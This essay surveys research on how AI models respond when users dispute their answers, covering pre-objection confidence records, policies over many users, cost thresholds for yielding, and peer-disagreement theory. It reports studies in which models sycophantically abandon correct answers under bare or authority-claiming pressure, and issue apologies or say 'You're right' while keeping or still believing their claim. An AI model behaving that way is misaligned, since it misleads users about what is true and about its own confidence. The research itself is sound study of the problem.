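Software can check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested such checkers on research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Its method found more of the known errors and raised fewer false alarms than the other checkers. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that the authors hadn't noticed or mentioned.

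A proof checker such as Lean gives much stronger assurance. Once someone has written the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved, so it would reject a step that depended on a sign error. If Lean has accepted a proof and the user says only "No, that's wrong," the assistant has almost no reason to doubt the formal theorem.

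Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what the user intended. Suppose a user asks whether *a* − *b* is always at least zero, and the assistant states this in Lean for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 here, because the natural numbers have no negatives, so it accepts a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. That is false for ordinary subtraction, so the user would be right to object even though the proof is valid. After an objection to a checked proof, the assistant should compare the formal statement with the user's question rather than recheck the proof. People still do this kind of work on the research-level tests in *Beyond Benchmarks*, which include theorems to prove in Lean. Software generates most of the questions, and staff review them by hand.

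### Writing down the evidence before the user replies

An earlier check helps only if the assistant still gives it proper weight after the user objects. When Bui gave agents a bare complaint about a code change, their confidence fell about as much for requirements the code met as for those it didn't. Bui's method, called Thinking-in-Bets after a book by Annie Duke, has the agent write a private record before it sees the user's reply. For each important claim, the agent notes its confidence and its evidence, such as a passing test, or writes "none (guess)". It also lists the approaches it has already rejected. The record keeps the agent's assessment separate from the dispute, much as Independence requires.

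When the user replies, the agent works out which claims the message concerns and follows this rule:

| Confidence in the claim | Vague objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case fails | Check the reported fault and change the work only if the check finds an error |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before changing anything, if several doubtful claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

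Bui first tested this on code reviews. Five Gemini models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then judged again after a bare complaint. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that the code met a requirement when they had no record (744 of 6,074), compared with 0.02% when they had one (1 of 6,130). An agent that ignored every complaint would do just as well on this measure, so the tests that included valid objections are more informative.

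In one of those tests, the five models reviewed 20 finished reports and calculations. Fifteen were correct and received mistaken criticism, and five were flawed and received a valid correction.

| Method | False reversals | Flawed reports fixed | Reports correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% | 58% |
| Record written after the criticism | 45.3% | 96% | 65% |
| Record written before, without confidence figures | 42.7% | 92% | 66% |
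| Record written before, with confidence figures | 12.0% | 92% | 89% |

The fall from 96% to 92% is a difference of one report out of 25. Bui attributes the improvement to writing the record before the criticism arrives, and the second and fourth rows support this. But the third row shows that writing it early isn't enough. The version without confidence figures also used a different rule for revising, so it is unclear which change made it less effective.

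Simply telling models to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence may achieve most of the benefit. In a separate run with four of the models, this instruction reduced false reversals on these reports from 35 out of 60 to 4, and the full record reduced them to 0. The record had a clearer advantage when users reported real bugs in unfinished code. Agents told to stand firm left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports, while agents with a record responded to all 11. But ordinary agents also responded to every valid report they received.

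Bui also tested bare objections on exam questions that the models had answered correctly half the time. The score averaged the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected, so an assistant that never changed its answer would score 50%. Without a record, four models scored between 26% and 55%, and three of them would have scored higher by ignoring the user. With a record, they scored between 45% and 62%. Two of the four scored slightly higher with a strongly worded prompt not to change their answers than with a record.

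A record can hurt an assistant's performance when it contains guesses. On a set of financial questions, the smaller models' first calculations were often wrong, and more than 70% of the simulated users' replies contained helpful hints. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 74% of these tasks without a record and 42% with one. Records also lowered completion rates in coding sessions that mixed mistaken complaints with valid bug reports. Across four models, ordinary agents completed 44% of the tasks, compared with 28% for agents that wrote a record before every reply and 36% for agents that wrote one only when unsure.

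An assistant can mistakenly record an objection as evidence that its answer is wrong. In one session, an agent's code had met all six of its goals, and the agent kept the code after a vague complaint. But in its next record, it wrote that the code needed revision and cited the complaint as the reason. After another complaint, it rewrote the code, which then failed to meet five of the six goals. An assistant should therefore record who said what separately from what its checks found.

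All the users in these interactive tests were simulated, and their mistaken criticism was usually brief. Real users often mix valid and mistaken points in one message. Bui also tested only Google's Gemini models and chose the rule's thresholds by hand, so other assistants might need different thresholds.

In the bridge example, the rule may protect the assistant's answer too much. Suppose the assistant had recorded 1874 with 0.8 confidence and "none (guess)" as its evidence. Under the table's rule, it would keep the date after a bare objection and ask what is wrong. Yet if the user is a peer, the objection should lower its confidence to about 0.45. Asking is sensible, but the assistant shouldn't hold on to a confident guess as firmly as a date it has looked up.

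### When no check is available

If the assistant can't search for the bridge, it has to weigh the user's opinion. A record of its confidence from before the objection still helps, because the assistant can apply the objection's likelihood ratio to that confidence.

The assistant shouldn't claim to have checked an answer when it hasn't. When Bui's models had no tools for the exam questions, asking them for evidence often produced filler such as "checked manually", and accuracy fell slightly. If an answer such as 1874 came from memory, the assistant should record that.

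The user may be able to check even when the assistant can't. Someone who lives near the bridge could look at the plaque, and someone with the restaurant receipt could add up the prices. Checking may be easier than explaining how they know the answer is wrong, and it gives both sides new evidence.

Some questions have no decisive check. Two historians who disagree about Truman's motives can reread the documents, but either may misread them the same way again. An assistant in such a dispute can look for documents it hasn't used or ask another competent reader. Until it finds something new, it has to choose between giving both readings equal weight and favoring its own.

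## Should the assistant follow one policy for all users who object?

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant when a particular bridge opened, are told 1874, and reply, "No, that's wrong." Some know the bridge well, and others are thinking of a different one. If their conversations are otherwise identical, the assistant can't tell these people apart and will respond to nearly all of them in the same way. Developers who train it to keep its answer in one of these conversations are in effect training it to do so in all of them.

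Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) advises Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same potentially harmful request, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

### Equal weight in the long run

In *With All Due Respect*, Levinstein (2015) sets constraints on how you should expect to respond over many disagreements, whereas most philosophers ask how to respond to a particular one. Levinstein uses considerations of accuracy to derive that you should give your peers equal weight on average. The same considerations imply that if you think you and your peer are both reliable, you should usually give more weight to whichever of you has the stronger opinion in the case at hand.

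When an assistant multiplies its odds by a peer's, the party with the stronger opinion largely decides each case, but both parties can get the same weight over several cases. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident that one bridge opened before 1880, and the peer gives this a 40% chance. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 93%, close to the assistant's figure. For another bridge, the assistant is at 60% and the peer at 5%, and multiplying gives 7%, close to the peer's figure. Over the two cases, both parties get the same weight.

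A bare objection doesn't show how strong the user's opinion is, but the assistant can still give way more easily when its confidence in its own answer is 0.6 than when it is 0.99.

For most people, the long-run results of a rule for handling disagreement are hypothetical. Christensen and his friend may split a few hundred bills in their lives, and they won't check them all. A popular assistant may face thousands of disputes about dates in a week, and its developers can look up the correct answers for a sample and use them to score any rule they are considering.

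Suppose the assistant stays at 0.8 in 1,000 yes-or-no disputes with peers who are at 0.2, and each side is right half the time. The assistant's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.34. If it moves to 0.5 each time, its score is 0.25. Averaging helps with other numbers too. For any two credences *a* and *b* in a claim, with *y* equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false,

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *y*)² = ½(*a* − *y*)² + ½(*b* − *y*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

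If you and a peer have the same Brier score over many questions, averaging your credences improves that score by a quarter of the average squared difference between them. Multiplying your odds together can improve it more when your peer has separate evidence.

An assistant can give users' objections equal weight without yielding to half of the people who object. Suppose 30% of objections to a certain kind of answer are right, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. An assistant that yielded to a random 30% of users would make the right choice 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% if it kept all its answers. It should therefore treat these users alike and hold each answer with 0.7 confidence.

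### What a policy costs

Whether to yield also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Bui gives the expected cost per objection as

*q*·c_break·p_FR + (1 − *q*)·c_miss·(1 − p_SC),

where

- *q* is the share of objections that are mistaken;
- c_break is the cost of abandoning a right answer;
- p_FR is the share of mistaken objections that lead to a false reversal;
- c_miss is the cost of keeping a wrong answer;
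- p_SC is the share of valid objections that lead to a successful correction.

If the assistant always yields, and yielding always fixes a wrong answer, p_FR and p_SC are both 1 and the cost is *q*·c_break. If it always keeps its answer, both are 0 and the cost is (1 − *q*)·c_miss. Always yielding is therefore cheaper when *q*·c_break is less than (1 − *q*)·c_miss, which means when

*q* < c_miss/(c_break + c_miss).

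After a user objects, the assistant's confidence in its answer should equal *q*, the share of objections that are mistaken. If 40 of 120 objections are mistaken, for example, its confidence should be one third. Treating unknown users as peers on yes-or-no questions means assuming that *q* is one half.

Suppose 70 of every 100 objections are mistaken. An assistant has written code that passes its tests. Repairing the code after an unnecessary rewrite would take three hours, while a missed bug would take only one hour to fix, because the user would soon hit it again and send the error message. The assistant has also drafted a contract. Restoring a clause it had wrongly changed would take one hour, but renegotiating a faulty clause after signing would take nine.

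| Task | Yield if *q* is below | Cost of always yielding, per 100 objections | Cost of never yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested code | 0.25 | 210 hours | 30 hours |
| Draft contract | 0.90 | 70 hours | 270 hours |

The assistant should keep the code and revise the contract, even though users are right equally often about both.

These thresholds make the assistant yield too often if it doesn't know what to replace its answer with. If yielding fixes only a share *s* of wrong answers, the threshold becomes *s*·c_miss/(c_break + *s*·c_miss). With *s* at 0.25, the contract's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.69, and never yielding becomes the policy with the slightly lower expected loss.

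*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that models often fail to fix a wrong answer even when others supply the right one. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. When all six peers gave the right answer, the models corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. The questions they first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

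### How often are users' objections right?

No one seems to have published a count of how often users' objections in real conversations are right. Huang's study of WildChat comes closest. Users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. Combined with the separate pushback rates for correct and incorrect replies, these figures imply that about 27% of the challenging replies and 20% of the endorsing ones were incorrect. Roughly three in ten objections to either kind of reply were therefore right, which puts *q* at about 0.7.

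This estimate is rough, partly because two language models agreed only moderately on which replies were correct. The model that identified pushback also missed 4 of 20 short messages in which users repeated a request the assistant had challenged, so the study may undercount short objections.

The conversations also date from July 2025 or earlier, and *q* rises as assistants improve, even if users don't change. If an assistant's endorsements were correct 95% of the time and users still objected to 7.2% of correct ones and 12.2% of incorrect ones, only about one objection in 12 would be right.

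Objections are much more common in coding. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. In the sessions that used Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The researchers sorted pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, but didn't record whether the user was right. Many of these users were probably objecting that the code wasn't what they wanted, and people are seldom wrong about that. A *q* of 0.7 could therefore be far too high for coding.

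An objection can be right about what the user wants and still lead to a worse answer to the original request. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare chatbots' replies before and after users complained. The model scored the later reply higher 74% of the time when it took the complaint into account, but only 29% of the time when it didn't. Before developers count valid objections, they have to decide whether to judge replies against the original request alone or to take the complaint into account too.

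### Can a policy avoid both kinds of error?

Training an assistant to keep right answers under pressure often makes it less likely to correct wrong ones, and vice versa. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, compared three training methods on 800 medical questions. If a model's first answer was wrong, they gave the model valid clinical evidence and checked whether it corrected itself. If the first answer was right, they pressured the model without giving evidence and checked whether it kept the answer. The overall score combines the results of both tests. The table also shows how many right answers a small Llama model kept through three rounds of pressure after training with each method.

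| Training method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98% | 11% | 36% |
| PBT | 78% | 61% | 68% |
| R-FT | 60% | 99.8% | 90% |

The method that was best at accepting corrections had the worst overall score, but that ranking depends on the mix of questions. After training, the Llama model's first answers were right about three quarters of the time, so the overall score depended mostly on standing firm. If accepting a mistaken objection is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the table's figures imply that DuET-PD would be best when fewer than about 28% of objections were mistaken, and R-FT when more than about 33% were.

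In principle, a model could have done well on both halves of this test, because only the valid objections came with evidence. R-FT trained models on conversations in which the first answer was right, which may be why they rejected good evidence 40% of the time.

The trade-off is harder to avoid when users object without giving a reason. Valid and mistaken objections then use the same words, so the assistant can tell them apart only by how sure it is of its own answer or by something else in the conversation. Bui tried four increasingly insistent prompts telling models to stand firm. As the prompts got stronger, the models resisted more mistaken hints but also accepted fewer valid ones.

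In Qu and colleagues' study, the models that abandoned more right answers also corrected more wrong ones. Gemma abandoned 18% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong, and corrected 5% of its wrong answers when they were all right. The figures were 61% and 40% for Mistral, 80% and 59% for Llama, and 96% and 98% for Qwen. If half of all objections were mistaken, and abandoning a right answer were as bad as keeping a wrong one, every model except Qwen would have done worse than one that never changed its answer.

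### When the average is wrong about the user

A policy based on averages can be unfair to experts. Suppose 90 of every 100 objections about bridges come from casual users, who are right 30% of the time, and 10 come from railway historians, who are right 90% of the time. Overall, 36 of the objections are right. If wrongly keeping an answer is as bad as wrongly changing it, an assistant following this policy should keep its answers, and so reject nine valid corrections from historians. The policy could also be unfair to the expert on Italian comics in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

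The assistant might be able to recognise the historians because they mention the engineer or the railway company. If it yields only to them, its mistakes fall from 36 to 28. Dividing users into groups never makes the expected outcome worse as long as developers know how often each group is right, because they can always apply the same policy to every group.

A historian who writes only "No, that's wrong" would still get the response meant for casual users. This is frustrating for the historian but reasonable given what the assistant knows. If the assistant asked how the user knows, the historian could easily show expertise that casual users lack.

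It is also unclear which average to use. The bridge dispute concerns a date, a railway and a small town, and users may be right at a different rate on each of these topics. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The narrowest groups contain few examples. If developers check 20 objections about small-town bridges and find that 12 were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 36% to 81%, which is too wide to show whether such objections are usually right.

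The choice of group changes the policy only if it moves *q* across the threshold, which it often doesn't. For the draft contract, where the threshold is 0.9, the assistant should yield whether *q* is 0.4 or 0.8.

Another worry is that a single policy makes everyone's errors the same. If pupils tell 1,000 different teachers that the seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the sun, some teachers may give in, but others will correct them. An assistant that gave in could mislead all 1,000 pupils, leaving none with the right answer to pass on to the others. Varying its responses at random would make the errors less uniform but would also add errors, as in the example where yielding to a random 30% of users lowered accuracy from 70% to 58%. With a shared policy, however, developers who find a fault can fix it for everyone.

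Developers can reduce these problems by making the policy depend on the topic and on how detailed the objection is. If a user objects without giving a reason, the assistant could maintain that London is the capital of the UK but become much less sure of when a local bridge was built. If a user says a particular input makes the code fail, the assistant could test that input. It would still treat identical conversations the same way.

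A policy that depends only on the assistant's confidence is too crude. In one of Bui's tests, four models reviewed code under a rule never to change a judgement held with more than 0.75 confidence. Their average score for keeping right judgements and correcting wrong ones was about 50%, no better than if they had ignored every objection. Without the rule, they scored between 56% and 77%.

The policy also shouldn't depend heavily on details anyone can invent. In the medical study, the older model GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its right answers when the user repeatedly asked it to check them, but 96% when the user claimed to be the chief of medicine. Any of the 1,000 people asking about the bridge could claim to be a railway historian.

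## Can the assistant change what it says without changing what it believes?

A user's objection can change the assistant's confidence in its answer (1874), what it tells the user, both, or neither. "Confidence" here means a probability the assistant states or shows in its outputs, not a belief in the human sense. The table gives a possible reply to "No, that's wrong" for each combination.

| Confidence in 1874 | Answer | Reply |
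|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | Changes | "I'm no longer sure when it opened. It may well not have been 1874." |
| Stays at 0.99 | Stays the same | "The railway's opening notice is dated 1874, so I still think it opened then." |
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | Stays the same | "It opened in 1874." |
| Stays at 0.8 | Changes | "You're right, I apologise. It wasn't 1874." |

The first two replies tell the user what the assistant now thinks, though it could still be wrong about the bridge. The third misleads by omission, because the user will assume the assistant is as sure as before. The fourth is worse, because the assistant denies something it thinks is probably true. That reply also looks like a second opinion, though it only repeats the user's own.

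### Apologies that concede nothing

An assistant can also sound as if it has given way when it hasn't. For example, it might reply "I apologise for the mistake. The bridge opened in 1874" when 1874 was its original answer. Alnasser and colleagues found that this is common. The 14 models they tested validated the user in 85% of replies and maintained their claim in 65%. Across 32,340 replies to scripted challenges, the models explicitly apologised in 33%, and 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim.

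When the models didn't apologise, they maintained the claim 68% of the time. These figures imply that a model was only about 1.3 times as likely to apologise when it had changed its claim as when it hadn't. The wording of the challenge made more difference: models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

An assistant that still thinks the user is wrong can sincerely say "I'm sorry for the confusion", but "You're absolutely right" would be false. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may read an apology as a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. Their study used scripted users, so it can't show how often that happens.

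In the other replies, the models softened the claim (18.4%), dropped it (15.1%) or replaced it (1.5%). Challenges such as "That's baseless" don't suggest another answer, which may be why replacement was rare.

A language model sorted the replies into these four categories. On a sample of 320 replies, it chose the same category as a human annotator 71% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 69% of a smaller sample. Much of the difficulty was in judging how far a claim had changed. Where both annotators had chosen the same category, the model matched them only 45% of the time, but this rose to 85% when softened claims were counted as kept and replaced claims as dropped.

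The 83% figure for replies in which the models kept or softened their claims is therefore more reliable than the 65% figure for replies in which they left their claims unchanged. The 59% figure for apologies has the same weakness as the 65% figure, although the model identified the apologies themselves almost perfectly.

The softened claims are also hard to interpret because the categories describe only the text of a reply. An assistant that kept 1874 but reported less confidence would presumably fall into this category, and so would one that became vaguer to placate the user while its own estimate stayed the same.

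### When the best answer survives

Suppose an assistant is 90% confident that the answer is 1874, and an objection lowers this to 70%. The year 1874 is still by far the most likely, so an assistant that gives only its best answer would give the same one as before. But its estimated chance of being wrong has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

Changing the confidence the assistant states could change what the user should do. Suppose the user is ordering a plaque that would cost $500 to replace, and an archivist would confirm the date for $60. At 0.9 confidence, the expected cost of a mistake is $50, so paying the archivist isn't worthwhile. At 0.7, it is $150, so the user should pay.

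Withholding answers that fall below a fixed level of confidence doesn't solve the problem. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett considers the view that believing something means having confidence in it above a threshold, such as 0.75. Barnett imagines someone who knows they get 74% of a certain kind of difficult maths problem right. On this view, they don't quite believe their answers, but each answer still seems right to them and is more likely to be correct than not. Likewise, an assistant that gave a date only when its confidence was above 0.75 would withhold a date with a 70% chance of being right, even though the user would probably want to know it.

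An honest assistant keeps its answer and reports its lower confidence: "I still think 1874 is the most likely year, but since you disagree I'm less sure, perhaps 70%." It also shouldn't exaggerate its doubt by saying "I could easily be wrong" when it is 95% confident, because that would mislead the user too.

Confidence can also fall below one half while the best answer stays the same. After a peer's bare objection, an assistant that started at 0.8 should be only 0.45 confident that the bridge opened in 1874, but every other year is still much less likely. It could say, "1874 is my best guess, but it's slightly more likely that the bridge opened in some other year."

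### May the assistant assert what it doubts?

Some philosophers think people may assert claims they don't fully believe, at least when doing research. If this applies to assistants too, an assistant whose confidence has fallen to 0.7 could keep saying "It opened in 1874" without qualification.

In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg argues that nobody can justifiably believe either side of a dispute that is long-standing, divides large groups and is connected to many other disputes. Many philosophers hold that we should assert only what we justifiably believe. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Assertion* explains, these claims cannot both be true if philosophers are sometimes entitled to assert their controversial views.

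Goldberg solves this by letting the standard for assertion depend on what the speaker and hearer both take the purpose of the conversation to be. Philosophers know they are unlikely to settle such a dispute, so they expect a speaker only to regard a view as defensible and be ready to defend it. A speaker who does both is sincere, even without believing the view.

Goldberg suggests that such a speaker should normally think the view more likely to be true than false. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* doesn't require this. It describes *endorsement*, a commitment to a theory for the purposes of inquiry, which can be rational even when the theory is probably false. For instance, if a theory is easy to test and few people are working on it, those facts give researchers a reason to pursue it but little reason to believe it. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren went against the consensus when they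 defended the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which turned out to be right.

In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher gives the example of the biologist Greger Larson, who has asserted in print that dogs were domesticated twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said "7 out of 10" at most, which is also the assistant's confidence in 1874. Fleisher thinks Larson's assertion is perfectly proper.

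But Fleisher's permission doesn't cover everything a researcher asserts. Colleagues expect to argue about a biologist's claim about how many times dogs were domesticated, but they expect to rely on the biologist's report of a DNA test result, so the report has to meet a much higher standard. A user who asks when a bridge opened will rely on the date in the same way. Fleisher also says that people should follow their actual confidence, not their endorsements, when they bet, do engineering or give advice on public policy.

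Goldberg's account leads to the same conclusion. If you tell me where the Empire State Building is, knowing that I need directions, I expect you to know. When a speaker doesn't know how a hearer will use a claim, it has to be reliable enough for whatever use the hearer has in mind. Assistants are often in this position, since the person asking about the bridge might be curious or might be about to order the plaque. At 0.7 confidence, "It opened in 1874" is therefore too strong, but "It probably opened in 1874" is fine.

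An assistant can ask the user for a reason without pretending to be surer of 1874 than it is. It therefore doesn't need to defend 1874 to promote inquiry, even if doing so might provoke the user into giving a reason.

The permission does seem to apply when a user asks for one side of an argument, such as the strongest case that Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union, because both parties know the assistant is acting as an advocate. But the user might paste the argument into a report whose readers take it for the assistant's considered opinion. Fleisher accepts that researchers' assertions can reach audiences who misunderstand them, but thinks the benefits of debate outweigh this risk. An assistant has less excuse for taking it, because it can label the argument as one-sided with almost no effort.

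Philosophers disagree about whether even researchers may assert what they don't believe. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that researchers should believe certain claims they publish, and Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, also opposes publishing what one doesn't believe. But Beebee, in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, holds that asserting something in philosophy doesn't require any particular degree of belief. This dispute concerns what researchers may say to one another, so developers needn't settle it to decide how an assistant should answer a question about a bridge.

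### Reporting two figures

Barnett's own proposal is more useful to an assistant. He thinks philosophers should hold the views that seem right to them when they set aside who agrees or disagrees. He calls this attitude an *inclination*. Philosophers' overall confidence should take other people's opinions into account, and it may favour a different view.

One of his examples is a five-person team that votes on the answers to logic problems. Vi is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 75% of the time. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote for their own answers, it is right about 93% of the time, even though each of the others should trust Vi's answer more than their own. With these numbers, the team would be just as accurate if only one member copied Vi, but its accuracy drops when all four do because it loses the information in their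 separate answers.

Barnett thinks people should sometimes not act on their inclinations. He imagines a doctor, Holly, who thinks drug Y works better than drug X. Of the 50 doctors who treat the illness, 45 favour X, and in past disagreements the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly may do research on Y, but she should prescribe X. An assistant giving advice is in the same position as Holly with a patient, so its recommendation should reflect its confidence after considering the user's objection.

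Even so, the assistant has a reason to mention its earlier confidence. *Six Roles for Inclination* points out that people's inclinations carry information about their independent judgments, which others need when combining opinions. Suppose the assistant is 0.8 confident that the bridge opened before 1880, and the user, an equally reliable peer with separate knowledge, is 0.2 confident. Once each learns the other's opinion, both should be at 0.5.

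Suppose the assistant moves to 0.5 and reports only that figure. The user could reasonably take this to mean that the assistant has no idea, and so stay at 0.2. The user doesn't know that the figure already takes their own opinion into account, so they don't correct for that when weighing it. It would be better for the assistant to say, "Before you objected, I'd have put it at 80%. Taking your view into account, I'd now say 50%."

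### Telling a changed answer from a changed estimate

An assistant that yields may have changed its estimate or only its reply, so researchers need to measure the estimate separately from the reply. After each persuasive message, Huang and colleagues asked the model the original question again, told it to return only "Yes" or "No", and took its answer from the probabilities it gave to the first token. They used this separate check because a model may reject an argument in its reply while its answer to the question shifts. They left the checks out of the conversation history so that one couldn't influence the next.

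Asking a model for a confidence figure during the conversation can alter the result. When Huang and colleagues prompted models to state their confidence, the models gave in sooner.

The separate question has limits too. The study's main measure counts only reversals, so a model whose probability for "Yes" fell from 0.9 to 0.7 would count as unchanged, even though the token probabilities would show the drop. The models were also small or fairly old, and the study gave them arguments rather than bare objections.

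A more basic problem is that the answer to the separate question is also an output. The model produces it with the persuasive messages still in view, so whatever made it yield in its reply may make it yield again. If the two answers differ, at least one misrepresents the model's estimate, but matching answers could mean either that the model revised its estimate or that it accommodated the user both times. Telling the model that only a private grader will see its answer doesn't settle this, because a trained habit of agreeing could persist even then.

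Other researchers look inside the model. Shapira and colleagues review studies that link sycophantic agreement to particular components and to directions in the model's internal activity, which are patterns across many of its numbers. In some of these studies, altering the components reduced the agreement. But a pattern can predict agreement without causing it, so finding one doesn't show how the model came to agree.

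Disabling parts of a model gives better evidence of causes, but it doesn't answer this question either. The weights that Shapira and colleagues disabled also helped the models learn from reliable sources, so the models may have been revising their estimates too readily and reporting the new estimates accurately. Shapira and colleagues accept that they can't directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says.

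It would also be hard to build a detector for replies that don't match the model's estimate. To train one, developers would need examples in which they already knew that the reply and the estimate differed, and they would have to identify those examples from the model's other outputs. The detector could only be as reliable as their labeling of those examples.

Developers can get some evidence of whether an assistant's estimate has changed by comparing several outputs. Suppose an assistant tells the user, "You're right, it wasn't 1874," but still answers 1874 to differently worded questions in the same conversation, and writes "Opened 1874" when the user asks for a plaque. It has probably changed only what it said. If all these outputs move away from 1874, the estimate is more likely to have changed, but the assistant could also be accommodating the user in every task.
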